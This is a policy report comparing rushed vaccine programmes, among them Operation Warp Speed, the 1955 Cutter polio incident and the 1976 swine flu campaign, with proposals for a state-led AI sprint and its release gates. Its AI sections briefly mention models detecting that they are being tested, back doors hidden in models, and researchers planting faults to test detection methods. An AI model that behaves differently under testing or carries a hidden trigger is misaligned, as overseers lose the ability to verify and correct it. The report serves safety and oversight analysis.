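Six cases were enough to act on because the combination is so unusual and European regulators had just linked the same condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Acting was also urgent because doctors often treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse.

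The pause lasted ten days. By its end, officials had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, three of whom died. The rate was about seven per million doses in women under 50. The CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination, and the FDA added a warning.

In December 2021, the CDC recommended the mRNA vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. The FDA went further in May 2022, limiting Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to adults who could not get a different one or would otherwise refuse vaccination. By then, officials had confirmed 60 cases, or about 3.2 per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. The FDA withdrew the authorization in 2023 at the company's request.

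The six original reports came to about 0.9 per million doses, and the known rate had since more than tripled. Doctors who know about a side effect are more likely to recognise and report it, so a first count will often be too low.

Johnson & Johnson's trial did contain a warning, because the volunteer whose illness led to the October 2020 pause had the clotting disorder. The trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, so at a rate of 3.2 cases per million, there was only a 7 percent chance of even one case.

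| Harm | Group | Cases per million doses | Doses needed for a 95 percent chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, mRNA vaccines | Everyone | about 5 | 600,000 |
| Myocarditis, second Pfizer dose in 2021 | Boys aged 16–17 | 106 | 28,000 |
| Myocarditis or pericarditis, 2023–24 mRNA vaccines | Males aged 12–24 | 27 | 110,000 |
| Clots with low platelets, Johnson & Johnson | Adults | 3.2 | 940,000 |

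### Would a slower trial have found them?

Following the same volunteers for six months, instead of the two that the FDA required, would probably not have helped much, because these harms appear early. Anaphylaxis begins within minutes, vaccine-related myocarditis usually within a few days, and the clots typically within about two weeks. The trials would have needed far more people. Detecting even the most common harm in the table would have required vaccinating 28,000 boys aged 16 and 17, more than the total number of people Pfizer vaccinated in its main trial.

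The fast rollout helped reveal rare harms within months because so many people were vaccinated, but it also meant that millions had taken the vaccines before officials could warn them. American clinics had given 147.8 million doses by 27 March 2021, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to an unknown side effect, but it would also have left more people exposed to the virus.

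### The Baltimore plant

A phase 3 trial can show that a vaccine is safe when made properly, but it doesn't test whether every factory will make it properly. At-risk manufacturing went badly wrong at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which the government paid to help make the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, is the fullest account. The House's Democratic majority produced both this report and the subcommittee's report on the FDA, but the FDA's records support much of this one.

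Inspectors knew about problems at Emergent's plant before the government committed the money. On 1 April 2020, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS agency, found "substantial evidence" that the site was breaking manufacturing rules. An FDA inspection that month found inadequate training and poor separation between work areas. On 24 May, BARDA nevertheless gave Emergent a contract worth $628 million.

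Kadlec, one of the programme's originators, later said nobody had told him about the inspectors' findings before the award. He said he also had not known about further critical audits between June and September 2020, and called their findings "kind of a big deal."

On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson audited it that month and also found weak controls against contamination. One Emergent executive wrote privately that "room to improve is a huge understatement." The vaccine companies accepted Emergent's plans to fix the faults, and in July they finalised contracts worth $174 million and $482 million.

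AstraZeneca's vaccine went into production that summer and Johnson & Johnson's in November. During October and November, Emergent lost seven AstraZeneca batches to microbial contamination. In December, the two production lines began sharing a room for weighing ingredients, as rising output created more waste than the plant could easily handle. Staff who worked in controlled areas also removed waste, some of it through the shared room. Marks (2021), in *Assessment of certain Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine Batches*, concluded that AstraZeneca's virus most probably entered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine this way.

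FDA staff had visited Emergent in September 2020 and again in February 2021. They saw overcrowding, weak quality assurance and many new employees, and asked for improvements. About an hour before the inspectors' tour on the last day of the February visit, Emergent employees removed yellow "hold" tags from two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The tags marked a possible quality problem, and the employees put them back that evening.

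On 5 March, a laboratory test on one batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine gave a result outside its specification. The company ran further tests and finally found the contamination, which was AstraZeneca's virus. It told the FDA on 26 March. In April, the government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and paused Johnson & Johnson's. FDA inspectors then listed nine faults, including unsanitary conditions and poor training, as PharmTech reported.

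The second barrier was the FDA's power to withhold authorisation. The agency had not authorised Emergent's plant, so vaccine made there could not go to American patients. Woodcock's *FDA Continues Important Steps to Ensure Quality, Safety and Effectiveness* confirmed in April that no vaccine from the plant had been distributed in the United States. According to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, no contaminated doses ever reached the public.

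The FDA rejected four other batches made under the same conditions as the one that had failed its test, because Johnson & Johnson could not rule out contamination in them. But it relaxed its usual standard to accept two earlier batches, which the plant had made without fully complying with manufacturing rules. Their test results were good and Emergent had made them before the waste problem began, but Marks's memo also cites the public health emergency. The FDA announced the decision publicly and allowed exports only if it could share the plant's records with regulators in the receiving countries.

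The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) put the losses at more than 525 million doses, well above the programme's original target of 300 million. About 60 million of these expired in quarantine, and 225 million came from production that restarted in August 2021, after Operation Warp Speed ended. The FDA eventually released about 180 million doses from before the pause. Emergent received $330 million before HHS cancelled the contract.

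HHS had promised that Warp Speed would increase financial risk but not product risk. In the Baltimore case, that held true for patients because permission to make a dose was separate from permission to use it. But the harm was not only financial, since much of the world was short of vaccine in 2021. The early warnings also had too little effect. Marks told congressional staff "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's manufacturing experience would be enough.

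### What later studies found

The trials did not rule out harms that take years to appear. Some people made this argument during the pandemic, according to AusDoc's *Years on, did mass administration of mRNA vaccines cost unnecessary lives?* The largest direct test so far is a French study by Semenzato and colleagues (2025), *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality Among Adults*, which covered nearly everyone in France aged 18 to 59. It compared 22.8 million people who had a first mRNA dose in mid-2021 with 5.9 million who were unvaccinated that November, following them for a median of 45 months.

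About 0.4 percent of the vaccinated group died, compared with 0.6 percent of the unvaccinated group. After adjusting for social factors and 41 other illnesses, the researchers found that vaccinated people had a 25 percent lower risk of death.

The vaccine probably did not cause all of that difference. Vaccinated people had a lower risk of death whatever the cause, and the result was similar when the researchers left out deaths from severe COVID-19. People who chose vaccination were therefore probably healthier or more careful to begin with. The researchers suggested that unmeasured factors might play a part, according to Scimex's *Covid vaccines safe four years on, first long-term study suggests*.

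The French study is good evidence against a large hidden rise in deaths, but healthier habits among the vaccinated could still mask a small one. Its main comparison began six months after vaccination. For those first six months, the researchers compared the risk of death with the risk at other times relative to vaccination and found it 29 percent lower. That method reduces bias from lasting differences between people, but very ill people may put off vaccination, which would make the vaccine look safer than it is. Keeping the original placebo groups would have avoided much of this uncertainty, although they were far too small to measure rare deaths.

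A mid-2026 review in *The Lancet* covered laboratory work, trials and safety monitoring published from 2000 to the end of 2025. Gavi's *mRNA vaccines safe and effective, confirms Lancet review* reports its conclusion that serious side effects were rare, well understood and outweighed by protection against severe disease. That conclusion rests on billions of doses, a much better basis for judging rare harms than any trial.

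A Florida study that attracted attention in November 2026 is much weaker evidence. It found a 40 percent higher death rate in the year after a first dose of Pfizer's vaccine than after Moderna's, as CIDRAP's *Measles elimination at risk* reports. The state's surgeon general suggested this showed a danger. McDonald (2026), in *Florida’s Surgeon General Spins State COVID-19 Vaccine Comparison Study*, explains that the study does not show that Pfizer's vaccine caused any deaths. The study did not randomly assign people to the vaccines, and comparing two vaccines cannot show whether either is worse than no vaccine.

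### Trust and the mRNA cancellations

Keeping the phase 3 trials did not secure lasting public or political support. Vaccine scepticism grew during the pandemic, some of it directed at mRNA in particular, according to CIDRAP's *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective*. The CDC estimates that more than three-quarters of American adults completed the first course of vaccination, but fewer than a quarter took the 2023–24 vaccine. Not all of that decline reflects distrust, because by then most people had some immunity and less reason to fear the disease.

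In May 2025, during Trump's second term, HHS cancelled Moderna's nearly $600 million contract to develop a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reported. On 5 August, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the end of 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million. Trump's first administration had paid for much of the development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

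Kennedy's main stated reason was that the data showed mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." This is partly true, because protection against infection fades and the virus keeps changing. The *Lancet* article also acknowledges that the vaccines are less good at producing the long-lived cells that keep making antibodies. But Kennedy left out protection against severe illness and death, which is the main reason for using the vaccines.

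In its announcement, HHS promised "safer" vaccines and technologies with "stronger safety records," but it cited no new side effects, no rates of side effects and no studies. The cancellations are therefore evidence of a change in political priorities and add nothing to what is known about the vaccines' risks. Madad argues in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the cancellations put millions of lives at risk.

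The dispute also reached the FDA, which refused early in 2026 to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed course and took it to its outside advisers in June. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that FDA scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data before the meeting. The advisers backed the vaccine unanimously.

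## What happened in other rushed vaccine programmes?

Operation Warp Speed's success alone cannot show which of its features protected people, because officials might have been lucky. Other rushed vaccine programmes had some of these features and lacked others. In 1955, American officials licensed a polio vaccine after a very large trial, then released batches that contained live virus. In 1976, they vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came. In 2020, Russia and China each approved a COVID-19 vaccine before its phase 3 trial had begun.

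### The polio vaccine of 1955

A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, drove much of the rush to produce a polio vaccine. It sponsored a field trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Like Operation Warp Speed, the foundation ordered doses before knowing whether the vaccine worked. In August 1954, eight months before the trial results, it ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres from five companies to keep them in production.

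The trial results, released on 12 April 1955, showed that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed it within hours, as *'Injections-While-You-Dance'* recounts. The Public Health Service, which regulated vaccines at the time, had prepared by issuing provisional manufacturing standards a year earlier and inspecting the companies' plants. The quick licence was defensible because the trial was so strong. *Time* reported more than 400,000 inoculations in the trial and no cases of paralysis caused by the vaccine.

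But the children in the trial had received unusually well-tested vaccine. Each batch had to pass safety tests in three laboratories: the manufacturer's, Salk's and the Public Health Service's. Two of the first six batches failed in the government's laboratory and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests, because they contained live virus. The foundation's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks and let it start only after ten more batches had passed. The foundation then used vaccine from just two companies, Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis.

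Commercial batches got much less scrutiny, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). Officials released most of them after reading the manufacturer's records. They had finished their own cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half the batches, and tests in monkeys on six. The records also left out any batch that a company had thrown away, so officials could not see how often the process for killing the virus failed. Companies quite often found live virus after that process should have finished.

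A test on finished vaccine can easily miss a little live virus because the laboratory examines only a sample. If a batch contains an average of one live particle per litre, the chance that a half-litre sample contains none is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, so the batch would probably pass. A 100-litre batch would then carry about 100 live particles to clinics. The Public Health Service concluded that a final test was "in no sense a substitute for the many tests conducted along the way."

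On 25 April officials heard of a Chicago child who had become paralysed about a week after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. Five more reports about Cutter's vaccine arrived the next day, and on 27 April the surgeon general asked the company to recall all of it. The pattern of illness soon suggested that the injections were the cause, as 43 of the 55 paralysed children with complete records had first lost the use of the injected limb.

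Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall's *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* linked 204 polio cases to Cutter's vaccine, about three-quarters of them paralytic. Eleven people died. Of the 204, 79 had received the vaccine, 105 were relatives of vaccinated children and 20 were other contacts, so the vaccine also harmed people who had never agreed to take it. Many more people probably caught the virus without falling seriously ill. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* gives an estimate of 200,000 infections.

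The danger varied greatly between batches. Two Cutter batches used in Idaho led to 67 cases among 44,000 people, or about 152 per 100,000. Another batch went to 34,000 people and led to none.

The field trial was large enough to detect a problem of this size. Across all Cutter's batches, about 17 of every 100,000 recipients developed polio within a month. At that rate, there would have been about 70 cases among 400,000 vaccinated children. The trial did not reveal the danger because it used no Cutter vaccine and three laboratories had screened the batches it did use.

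Four other companies sold vaccine under the same weak rules, with a combined rate below one case per 100,000. One batch from Wyeth Laboratories came under suspicion, although repeated tests found no live virus in it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes 37 cases to Wyeth's vaccine and states that the company's problem stayed confidential. However, Langmuir and colleagues published their suspicions in January 1956, though without that figure. The rules had left the safety of each batch largely to the manufacturer, and most manufacturers happened to make their vaccine safely enough.

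The surgeon general suspended the whole vaccination campaign on 7 May, and officials began releasing vaccine again on 13 May under stricter standards. Companies had to test larger and more uniform samples, including some from the final containers. The government also made its standards compulsory, placed scientists in the plants during production and created a separate division to regulate vaccines. By that November, no batch released under the new rules had come under suspicion.

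The vaccine itself worked well. In New York State, excluding New York City, paralytic polio struck 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children that year and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. But confidence in it fell. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, vaccination rates dropped in many countries, and the episode helped push them towards an oral polio vaccine instead.

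### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended buying enough vaccine for the entire population. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

Officials had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but they could have waited to decide whether to inject it. Flu vaccine is grown in fertilised hens' eggs, and the manufacturers had just finished making the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that if farmers slaughtered the roosters as usual, production could not restart for several months. (Millar had run the campaign at the CDC.)

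*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, criticises Sencer for combining the two decisions. His memorandum gave his superiors about two weeks to accept or reject the whole plan. The government committed itself to mass vaccination in March, before it had to, on the evidence of one outbreak.

The campaign included the largest trials yet of a flu vaccine. They began in April with thousands of volunteers and measured immune responses and side effects, but they could not measure protection against swine flu because nobody was catching it. Several outside scientists had asked for a test of two doses in children, but the planners left it out because the whole campaign assumed one dose per person. In June the results showed that one dose either produced a weak immune response in children or gave many of them a fever. A second set of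 trials took until November, and by then there was enough suitable vaccine for only one child in twelve.

Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's outside advisers, asked early on what evidence would make officials change course. He wanted them to make the vaccine but store it unless the virus reappeared. Albert Sabin, the developer of the oral polio vaccine, argued for the same policy in June, by which time there had been no further outbreaks, even in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was nearing its peak.

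The CDC objected to a stockpile because of the time vaccination would take. Its staff thought a pandemic virus could spread widely in less than two months, while vaccinating the country would take two or three, plus two weeks for people to develop antibodies. If those estimates were right, a stockpile would have come too late for many people. Some state officials disputed them, and one told Neustadt and Fineberg that his state could have taken just six weeks to vaccinate everyone it could reach. The CDC's case was reasonable in March but grew weaker with every month that passed without an outbreak. The advisers still voted to continue.

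Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress accepted most of the legal risk in August. Vaccination began on 1 October. In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. More reports followed. Only one case of swine flu had been found that autumn, in a person with no traceable contact with pigs, and officials stopped the campaign on 16 December.

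The Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link between the 1976 vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome in adults. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* puts the risk at 9.5 times the usual rate, or about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. NEJM Clinician gives a lower range of 4.0 to 7.8 times the usual rate over the six weeks after vaccination.

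Among 40 million people, that rate means roughly 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The syndrome kills about 3 to 5 percent of patients, so the vaccine may have caused some 12 to 20 deaths. A trial would have needed to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including one extra case, so skipping or shortening the 1976 trials did not cause this harm. The risk would have been well worth taking in a severe pandemic, but none came, and the people vaccinated got almost no benefit.

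In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg endorse a GAO recommendation that the health department set formal points for reconsidering such decisions. They also say officials should have published their assumptions at the start. They suggest an automatic trigger, under which mass vaccination would begin only after a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the campaign three times. In the first two reviews, however, officials dealt with the trial results and the insurance problem and did not seriously reconsider whether to vaccinate.

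Sencer and Millar still defend the campaign because they think overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They point out that it reached 45 million people in ten weeks and its monitoring quickly found a rare side effect. But they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", and that a presidential initiative is harder to change or stop. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977. The effect on the public is less clear. Fewer people said they intended to be vaccinated over the autumn, but Neustadt and Fineberg found no good evidence of lasting damage to confidence in vaccines.

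### Sputnik V and the CanSino vaccine

President Vladimir Putin announced in August 2020 that Russia had authorised Sputnik V, a viral-vector vaccine from the state-run Gamaleya institute. Its developers had tested it on 76 people, in two trials of 38 each, and published the results three weeks after the announcement, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*. A side effect that none of the 76 suffered could still have affected up to about 1 in 25 recipients.

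Russia's health ministry approved the vaccine and, according to *Vaccine Development against COVID-19*, also sponsored its phase 3 trial with the Gamaleya institute. This would have made it awkward for the ministry to refuse approval. The authorisation was for limited use at first, and Russia still went ahead with the phase 3 trial. It began on 7 September, with a plan to give the vaccine to 30,000 people and a placebo to 10,000.

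*Mix-and-Match COVID-19 Vaccinations (Heterologous Boost)* reports interim efficacy of 91.6 percent in a trial of 21,977 adults. Serious illnesses of any kind affected 45 of 16,501 people in the vaccine group (0.27 percent) and 23 of 5,476 in the placebo group (0.42 percent). The trial's independent monitoring committee found that the vaccine had caused none of these illnesses.

Doubts about the data remained. According to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*, critics found suspiciously repetitive numbers in the published results of the early trials, and the European Medicines Agency opened its own review of the vaccine. *Next-Generation Adenoviral Vector-Based Vaccines for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2* reports that the animal safety studies have not appeared in peer-reviewed articles. Repeated numbers in a small early trial do not refute the result of a much larger one,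 but they make it harder to trust an institute that supplied both. Approving the vaccine before phase 3 had already raised concerns about its safety and efficacy, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*. The good results published months later therefore met with suspicion.

China moved even earlier, allowing its armed forces in June 2020 to use a single-dose viral-vector vaccine that the company CanSino had developed with military scientists, according to *COVID-19 Pandemic and Vaccines Update on Challenges and Resolutions*. The military therefore helped develop the vaccine and was also its first customer. In Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, the military handled supply and logistics while the FDA judged the vaccines.

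CanSino's phase 3 trial started that September. The company first announced an efficacy of about 65 percent, but the main analysis, based on 150 cases, put it at 57.5 percent. The uncertainty range was 39.7 to 70.0 percent, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Current Vaccines and Their Efficacies*. This result would have narrowly met the FDA's efficacy standard. *An Overview of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* reports no notable difference in serious side effects between the vaccine and placebo groups.

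If a vaccine skips a test and turns out to work, that does not show the test was unnecessary. In the summer of 2020 nobody knew how well CanSino's vaccine or Sputnik V would protect people. Both had produced antibodies in nearly all their early volunteers, yet the efficacy later reported was 58 percent for CanSino's vaccine and 92 percent for Sputnik V. A difference was plausible because CanSino's vaccine used a common human virus as its carrier, and people already immune to that virus tended to respond less well. Sputnik V used two different carriers to reduce this problem. But only the phase 3 trials could show how much it mattered, or whether either vaccine worked at all.

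Early approval could protect some people months sooner, which may make it a reasonable gamble for a small group at very high risk. It is much harder to justify for healthy people, including young soldiers, who have less to gain and may find it difficult to refuse.

### How the programmes compare

| | Who was in a hurry | Testing before use | Who could refuse | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
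| **Polio, 1955** | A charity and the government | Very large trial, but weak checks on batches | Public Health Service | 204 linked polio cases and 11 deaths |
| **Swine flu, 1976** | CDC leaders and the president | Trials of immune response and side effects | The vaccine regulator, health officials and the president | No epidemic, and roughly 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome |
| **Sputnik V, 2020** | Russian government | 76 volunteers | Health ministry, which also sponsored the trial | 91.6 percent efficacy, with disputed early data |
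| **CanSino, 2020** | Chinese government and military | Early trials only | Chinese authorities | 57.5 percent efficacy |
| **Operation Warp Speed, 2020** | White House and health department | Two completed phase 3 trials | FDA and the companies | About 95 percent efficacy, with rare harms found later |

The polio programme is the closest match to Operation Warp Speed. Both had a large, successful trial, doses made in advance and a quick decision, so those features can't explain why the polio vaccine paralysed children. The clearest difference was in the checks on manufacturing. In 2021 the FDA held back vaccine from the Baltimore plant until it had examined the batches, whereas in 1955 officials released Cutter's vaccine largely on the company's assurances.

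The swine flu campaign raises a different problem. Its vaccine was probably about as safe as officials could have established beforehand, but the need for it changed. Operation Warp Speed had some ways to stop, including halting rules in its trials and termination clauses in its contracts, but it never had to decide what to do with a tested vaccine when the disease was disappearing.

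## What would an Operation Warp Speed for AI do, and would building before testing be safe?

The danger a rushed vaccine posed to the public depended largely on who checked it before people used it. Plans for a fast, state-led push on AI also differ in who checks a model before its release. Some include a release gate, a test that a model must pass before anyone may use it, enforced by someone with the power to refuse, but the plan named after Operation Warp Speed does not include one.

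A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust billions of numbers called weights. This long first stage is called pre-training. In post-training, the developer improves the model's performance on particular tasks and adds safety features. The finished weights are a computer file, and anybody with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

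### What each plan would pay for

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wants the government to speed up AI itself. His *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) sets a goal called AIR-10, an AI system that does AI research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one. The term comes from a workshop where the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, consulted six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They doubted that the government could run such a project directly, because the best researchers work for a few private companies. Laye therefore prefers a partnership like the one that produced the vaccines.

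Under Laye's plan, the government would pay for a few ambitious research projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power and protect the work from hostile foreign powers. It would also set "benchmarks and tests for AIR-10." These would presumably measure whether a system had reached the tenfold speed-up, since he mentions no safety test and no one who could reject a model. He was certain that one year would be enough.

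The Institute for Progress proposes a two- to three-year national sprint on AI security. The target is Security Level 5, a standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments. The sprint would fund safer software, tamper-resistant chips, staff screening and mock attacks by government hackers every three months. It would eventually pay for a fully secure, government-owned data centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

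The security sprint has no release gate either, by design. The institute wants the country to have the tools ready in case it needs them, and leaves open whether companies would have to use them. Having the tools would not in itself slow AI down, which the institute considers an advantage.

An older proposal, Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), does include a safety gate, but it comes before training. Hammond wanted to sort AI research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work freely. To build models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. They could do the riskiest training only under official supervision, in government data centres with no connection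 to outside networks.

Despite its title, Hammond's project would also speed up AI. He wanted the government to train models far stronger than companies could afford, including possibly dangerous ones, to learn what such models could do years before they reached the market. He accepted some risk of creating a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, because he preferred to find out under controlled conditions. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, which is less than the cost of one secure data centre in the later sprint proposal.

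Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes much stricter gates. The setting is a single government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start one, and asks how to make it less dangerous if it does. Technical staff would have to convince a board of experts, voting by supermajority, at several points:

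- before pre-training starts
- after pre-training, before post-training
- before internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of the model
- before the model gets access to any further systems, data or computing power

Each time, the staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the next step. Nuclear engineers make a similar case when they show that they expect a reactor design to have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run at once, just as a Toyota worker can stop the production line, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

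| Plan | What the government would fund | Release gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Laye's AIR-10 programme** | Research projects, computing power and security for an AI that speeds up AI research | None |
| **Security sprint** | Protection of software, chips, staff and buildings | None, and companies might not have to use the tools |
| **Hammond's Manhattan Project** | Isolated data centres, safety research and very large models | Riskiest training only in government data centres |
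| **Central AGI project** | The AGI work itself, with audit, risk-monitoring and verification teams | Board vote at each stage of training and use |

### Which of these problems suits a crash programme?

D'Souza and colleagues set five conditions for repeating Operation Warp Speed. The problem should be nationally important, urgent, and too big for one agency to handle in its usual way. It should also have a well-defined technological goal and be one that the commercial market can't solve alone.

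They apply the conditions to two other problems. A cure for Alzheimer's disease fits them poorly, because it would earn its inventor a fortune without any special programme and may still need more basic research. Removing carbon dioxide from the air fits them well, because almost nobody profits from doing it and a government can state the goal as a number of tonnes at less than $100 each.

Faster AI looks much more like the Alzheimer's cure, because companies are already trying to automate AI research with their own money. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that they will fully automate it by 2028, according to an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter describing full automation as close. They asked the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" the work, which is nearly the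 opposite of what Laye had asked for a year earlier.

The case for urgency is also weaker than it was for vaccines. D'Souza and colleagues require losses that mount week by week, as they did in the pandemic. A supporter of faster AI could answer that people are dying now for lack of medicines that AI might help invent. In its essay on shaping AI progress, the Institute for Progress cites an estimate that a set of feasible medical technologies, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. But a government that wants a tuberculosis vaccine can pay for one directly and test it in trials of a well-understood kind.

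Fear of a foreign rival is the other source of urgency, and D'Souza and colleagues do count it, describing the atomic bomb and the moon landing as races. The threat of a rival is the strongest argument for Laye's plan, although a race also makes safety checks harder to keep.

Security and safety research fit the market condition better. If a foreign government hid a back door in an American model for use in a future war, its developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so the developer has too little reason to guard against it. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that do not. Secure data centres would require the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with chip makers and AI companies, and the vaccine programme was good at that kind of coordination.

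A crash programme is a poor way to do work that has to continue. D'Souza and colleagues point out that officials and companies tolerate exceptions to the normal rules partly because they expect the exceptions to end. After Operation Warp Speed wound down, the government struggled to coordinate vaccines against new variants. In Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, Alex Azar, the former health secretary, calls repeating the programme's intensity outside an emergency "a genuine challenge". A sprint could build a secure data centre, but developers keep producing new models, so somebody would have to go on checking them long after the sprint ended.

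### Can a government specify "safe advanced AI"?

The vaccine companies knew what they had to make because scientists had identified the virus and regulators could state the dose, the side effects they would accept and the minimum efficacy. With this kind of description, called a target product profile, companies know what to aim for and the buyer knows when to pay.

Operation Warp Speed was possible because the difficult science already existed. Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do* (2022) warns that the programme made no scientific discoveries, so its success doesn't show that federal money can solve many other problems as quickly. The Institute for Progress's 2023 study of the model likewise recommends it only where the government's request is explicit, narrow and achievable without a major breakthrough.

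"Safe advanced AI" is none of these. A vaccine has one purpose, while people can use the same AI model to write software, give medical advice or run a company's accounts. A model that is safe when it can only answer questions may be dangerous once it can spend money or change files. The specification would have to cover all those uses, and the model might also detect that it was being tested.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and a clear measure of success, from "wicked" ones, which keep changing as people try to solve them. It classes getting a current model to follow instructions as tame, and steering a whole population of rapidly improving AI systems as wicked. Operation Warp Speed handled a tame problem very well, but there is little reason to think that more money and military leadership would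 work as well on a wicked one.

Hastings-Woodhouse reaches a similar conclusion on safety grounds. Researchers cannot yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that strictly enforced its own safety gates would probably have to pause. A politician who had promised AGI by a fixed date would find a pause hard to accept. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that researchers still had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, though some insiders thought the problem could be fixed.

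Narrower goals are more promising. A secure data centre is the closest equivalent to a vaccine, because a government can list the attacks the centre must withstand and hire skilled people to attempt them. These tests cannot prove that every attack would fail, just as a phase 3 trial cannot rule out every side effect.

The technology may be less ready than the name "sprint" implies. The security proposal calls for research to bring new hardware protections to at least step 5 on the nine-step scale of technological maturity. mRNA vaccines had reached step 6 or 7 before the pandemic, so some of the hardware would finish its research programme less mature than the vaccines were when Operation Warp Speed started. Software improvements, staff screening and ordinary construction could begin sooner.

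Another fairly definite goal is verification, which means giving one party a way to check what another is doing with its AI chips, for example whether it is using them to train a new model. The institute's August 2026 report recommends prizes for verification technology and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Prizes are a form of pull funding, which works only if the judges can recognise a winner, as they probably could with verification technology.

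Better safety tests are harder to specify, because someone also has to check that the tests work. One way would be to plant hidden faults in models during training and pay for methods that find them. Hammond already wanted the government to train some AI systems to misbehave on purpose so that researchers could study them. With planted faults, a contract could set a clear measure of success, such as finding nine out of ten with few false alarms. The same method might still miss a fault that nobody had planted.

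### A dose in a warehouse and a model on a server

Operation Warp Speed's early manufacturing gambled mainly with money, because a dose in a sealed vial does nothing to anybody.

Building an AI data centre early is a similar gamble. If no new model passes its tests, the owner has spent a lot on a building it did not need. The loss may be smaller than for a vaccine plant, since the chips can run older models or do other work. The main danger is indirect, because people who have spent billions on a data centre will want to use it.

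A trained model is different because it can cause harm before anyone authorises its public release. Hastings-Woodhouse describes several ways this could happen.

The first is theft. Somebody who copies a model's weights has the whole model and, unlike somebody who steals a vial of vaccine, can make more copies for almost nothing. The developer cannot recall them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign government without their own government's help. This is a good argument for doing the security sprint before the state pays for any stronger models.

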